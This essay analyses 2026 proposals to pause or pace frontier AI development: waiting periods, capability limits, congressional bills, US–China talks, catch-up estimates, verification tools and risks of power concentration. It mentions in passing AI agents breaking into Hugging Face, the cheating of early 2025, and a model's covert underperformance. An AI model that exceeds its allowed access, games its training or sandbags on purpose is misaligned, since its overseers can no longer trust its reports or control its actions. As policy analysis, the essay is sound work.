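The American government has already restricted frontier models. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models were unavailable for several weeks while the company complied with export controls. OpenAI had to delay GPT-5.6's full release and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided it had similar capabilities. This is good evidence that a government can act quickly against its own companies, but the measures limited who could use finished models and did not stop the companies from developing new ones. In the comments on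 an essay by Katja Grace, one reader called a pause in public release without a pause in development "in many ways worse than useless", and another thought it greatly reduced outside scrutiny of systems that companies kept private.

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a pause. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*,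 Mowshowitz strongly endorsed the request but would have gone somewhat further. The letter alone changed nothing, but if governments built the tools, opponents of a slowdown could no longer argue that the means do not exist.

Dario Amodei's November essay contains a more definite plan. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally, submit to outside testing, and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block a release, an internal use or a training run that posed an unacceptable risk. No one could use a much more capable model to improve future frontier models until after a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could make much longer. Amodei wants this "speed limit" to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding.

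Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks it would do too little. In his group's model, a waiting period that began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. It would delay systems that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges. If the delay to white-collar automation grew in proportion to the waiting period, which the model does not establish, a five-year delay would take a waiting period of about three years.

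Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research, and he thinks a slowdown of the length he wants would require an agreement with China. Amodei says little about international coordination and calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Amodei's plan would still change the status quo substantially, because companies would no longer decide for themselves when a model was too dangerous to train. How much it slowed development would depend largely on how much the agency extended the wait.

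OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on 30 November that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman had already said in July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. The proposal could give competing companies a common stopping point, which they lack now.

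They would need a way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a 1 in 10 chance has a perplexity of 10, and better models score lower. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expects it to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, since that can make a model better at tasks but not at predicting text.

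That last objection matters for safety because heavy reinforcement learning accompanied both the cheating of early 2025 and Astra's covert underperformance. A limit based only on perplexity could therefore encourage the kind of training that companies find hardest to control. Kaplan's criticism is a reason to combine several measures, but it doesn't weaken the case for a common limit.

Neither plan is law, but three proposals in Congress overlap with them. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

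| Proposal | What distinguishes it | Limit as a means of restraint |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Creates the regulator and the power to block models | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model | Approval comes at release, when a company may already have used the model in its own research |
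| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft with one Republican supporter) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, and lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Most measures would start only after 18 months |

The SAFE AI Act would change the status quo most, because it would let officials slow AI progress generally as well as stop a particular model. But if Congress passed it on January 1, 2027, most of it would take effect in mid-2028. Geoffrey Irving expects superintelligence within two to three years, which would leave the government little time to use the new powers.

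International commitments are weaker. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Sharing alerts would help companies learn from each other's failures, but a signatory could keep every promise and still build superintelligence as fast as before.

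The United States and China are discussing AI. After a summit in September, the American side announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, and that, according to China's account, AI should stay "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. Nothing from these talks requires either country to slow down, but they make it harder to assume that China would refuse to discuss the matter.

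### Whether China would catch up

China has much less computing power for an AI race than the United States. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less efficient.

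A country with fewer chips can still catch up by using them better. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves every eight months. If the leader stops completely and the follower gets no more chips, the follower draws level after

8 × log₂(1/*s*) months,

where *s* is its share of the leader's computing power. A share of 10 percent gives about 27 months, and 7 percent about 31. If AI made the research go twice as fast, a follower with 7 percent would need only about 15. A pause might also make it slower, since the follower would have few chips for experiments and no new American models to learn from.

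Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, a much smaller gap than in hardware. Epoch's hardware comparison also covers only two data centres, not everything that Chinese companies can use at home or rent abroad. The hardware gap therefore does not show that an American pause would be safe for two and a half years. China might reach the present American level in about six months, but it would then have to make new advances with far fewer chips. *Stop AI now* likewise expects that China would not pull ahead immediately, and says the time it needed would depend partly on how hard it was racing.

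The catch-up objection is therefore strong against a long pause by the United States alone, but weak against a pause of a few months meant to bring China into an agreement. As a commenter on Grace's essay pointed out, the United States could resume development if China used the time to race.

Some of the lead might still be gone by then. Carlsmith takes this loss seriously, because an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI might gain permanent military and economic dominance. He thinks people who worry about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit the trade-off. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether the winner of the race could dominate the losers. They add that governments that believe this have a reason to start a war before their rival wins. Staying ahead could therefore also endanger the leader, and the danger grows as its victory looks more likely.

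### Whether anyone could check

Advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which come from very few suppliers and usually sit in big data centres that use a lot of power. Inspectors can look for all of these. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades the technology that governments would need to enforce a halt. "High" means that no technical obstacle remains, "medium" that real-world use would take significant effort, and "low" that no working prototype exists or that important details are still undefined.

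| Measure | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors | High |
| Inspecting data centres | High |
| Confirming that a chip factory has shut down | High |
| Moving AI chips into declared data centres | Medium |
| Monitoring AI researchers' computers and activities | Medium |
| Chips that report their own location | Low |
| Chips that monitor or restrict their own use | Low |
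| AI auditors that monitor development while preserving privacy | Low |

Governments could begin much of the basic work with existing methods. The least developed tools are mostly those that would make checking less intrusive, such as automated auditors that could spot forbidden work without revealing everything else. Barnett and colleagues do not grade measures on whether they are acceptable. They give their top grade to tracking important researchers, which many people would object to far more than to counting chips.

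They also suggest stopping the production of new AI chips. Countries could easily check this from outside, since the factories are large, expensive and few, and satellites or electricity records can show that one has closed. But a halt works only if the chips needed for dangerous AI do not exist yet. When they wrote, forecasters expected the world's computing power for AI to grow tenfold in two years. If it has grown at that rate, there is now about five times as much, and a halt in production alone would achieve less.

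Research on better algorithms is much harder to monitor than chips, because a small team can do some of it with hardware that inspectors have missed. Carlsmith compares this with the treaty against biological weapons, which had no effective verification. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme for years. Better algorithms also make any hardware that has escaped control more dangerous. He still thinks a large group of countries could be reasonably confident that nobody would build world-ending AI for at least a few years, provided they tightened the limits on computing power as methods improved. He is much less confident that such limits would work for decades.

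Letting development continue safely may be harder to arrange than stopping it. Suppose an American company wants an international body to approve its next model. To judge whether the model is safe, the body's staff may need to see how it works, and some of them may come from China or secretly work for the Chinese government. The American government would then assume that the company's methods had leaked, perhaps to a hidden project. A national regulator can keep a company's secrets from its competitors, but rival governments are unlikely to trust one another's inspectors to do the same.

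Carlsmith mentions better AI-assisted checks and more neutral evaluators as possible solutions, without claiming either would be enough. A simple halt avoids the problem for a while because nobody has to approve anything, but the problem returns when someone wants to end the halt.

### When to begin, and whether it would end

Many people would support a pause later but not yet. They hope to have more capable AI to help with alignment research during the pause, and fear that an early one would use up public patience before the danger is serious. In *AI pause* (2026), Grace responds that nobody can stop AI at exactly the right moment, because a pause takes time to arrange and development continues in the meantime. She also thinks pausing once would make it easier to pause again, since governments would have set up the systems for it and the public would have seen that it can work. Dickens (2026),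 in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, similarly argues that waiting would make a pause harder.

Commenters gave the COVID pandemic as a counterexample. Governments learned a lot about vaccines, but lockdowns became unpopular and may have made people less willing to accept restrictions next time. The comparison is imperfect because a halt to frontier research would disrupt most people's lives far less than a lockdown. Still, one reader gave roughly even odds that an early pause would make a later one less likely, for example if China caught up while nothing dangerous seemed to be happening.

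The commenters also disagreed about the restrictions on Fable 5. Some saw them as proof that Washington could tell the largest companies to stop and work out the details afterwards. Others replied that an agreement with China would need proposals, probably several rounds of negotiation, and perhaps another two years before it took effect. Both are probably right, since a domestic emergency stop may need little more than political will, while an international agreement has to be prepared years in advance. People who want the option of an international agreement later therefore have to start preparing now.

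Some people fear that a pause would never end. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Matthew Barnett gives the bans on human cloning and on inheritable changes to the human genome as precedents. Nobody knows whether governments will ever lift those bans, and he sees a considerable chance that a ban on AI would also become indefinite. wolajacy fears that investors would permanently lose confidence, and cites the recent market alarm over Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, to show how easily they are frightened.

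Events in 2026 count against this second argument, at least for short stops. Anthropic's best models were unavailable for several weeks, yet the company still raised a record $81 billion a few months later. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, then resumed. Neither case shows what investors would do during a five-year halt, when they could not expect any return from stronger models.

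Cloning is also a poor guide to AI. Few people lose much because they can't clone themselves, so there is little pressure to lift the ban, whereas companies, patients and armies would all have strong reasons to want AI development to resume. Grace adds that people who fear a permanent stop seem to trust themselves far more than they trust later generations. Her argument is convincing for a pause lasting centuries, but less so for the ten or twenty years that a cautious regulator might add because nobody could prove that the next step was safe.

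Governments could reduce that danger by giving the restrictions an end date, so that they would lapse unless renewed. They could also say in advance what evidence would end the pause. MIRI's draft agreement requires researchers to agree on proven methods, which may never happen. A standard more like Carlsmith's would let development resume once another year of waiting was likely to do more harm than good. But that judgment depends on how fast the risk is falling, which alignment researchers cannot currently measure.

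Barnett adds that the existing bans might end if they became impossible to enforce. The two main objections to a pause, that it would last too long and that it could not be enforced, are therefore in tension. If better algorithms soon let anyone build dangerous AI on hidden chips, the pause will not last forever. It could still fail in both ways if it kept binding law-abiding countries long after others had learned to evade it.

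### Who would hold the power

Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraining AI development is that it could concentrate power. Ordinary domestic regulation worries him less, because an aviation authority, for example, can forbid an unsafe aircraft without owning an airline. The danger grows if countries merge their AI development into a single project, or if one country uses overwhelming military strength to stop all the others, because whoever decided when AI was safe would then also control the most powerful systems.

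A reader of *AI pause will likely backfire* thinks critics exaggerate this danger. The reader argues that people had similar fears about controlling nuclear weapons, but the world mostly contained those weapons without a global dictatorship. That is a fair answer to the claim that any international control leads to tyranny. The comparison also supports controlling chips, which inspectors can find and count much as they do nuclear material. It is much weaker for controlling algorithms, because no nuclear treaty has required governments to watch what scientists everywhere write on their computers.

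The present race also concentrates power. A company or government that reached superintelligence first might gain control over everyone else, and a slower pace would leave more time to build checks against that. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among several independent bodies, publishing what they do, and giving their powers an expiry date. He doesn't think anyone should assume these protections would be enough.

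A long pause would restrict liberty much more than a short one. For a pause of a few years, governments might need to monitor little more than chip factories and large data centres. To hold AI back for decades, they would also have to find small clusters and police research, with the kind of surveillance that Carlsmith calls "extremely scary in itself". Faster alignment research would reduce the need for that surveillance by shortening the pause.
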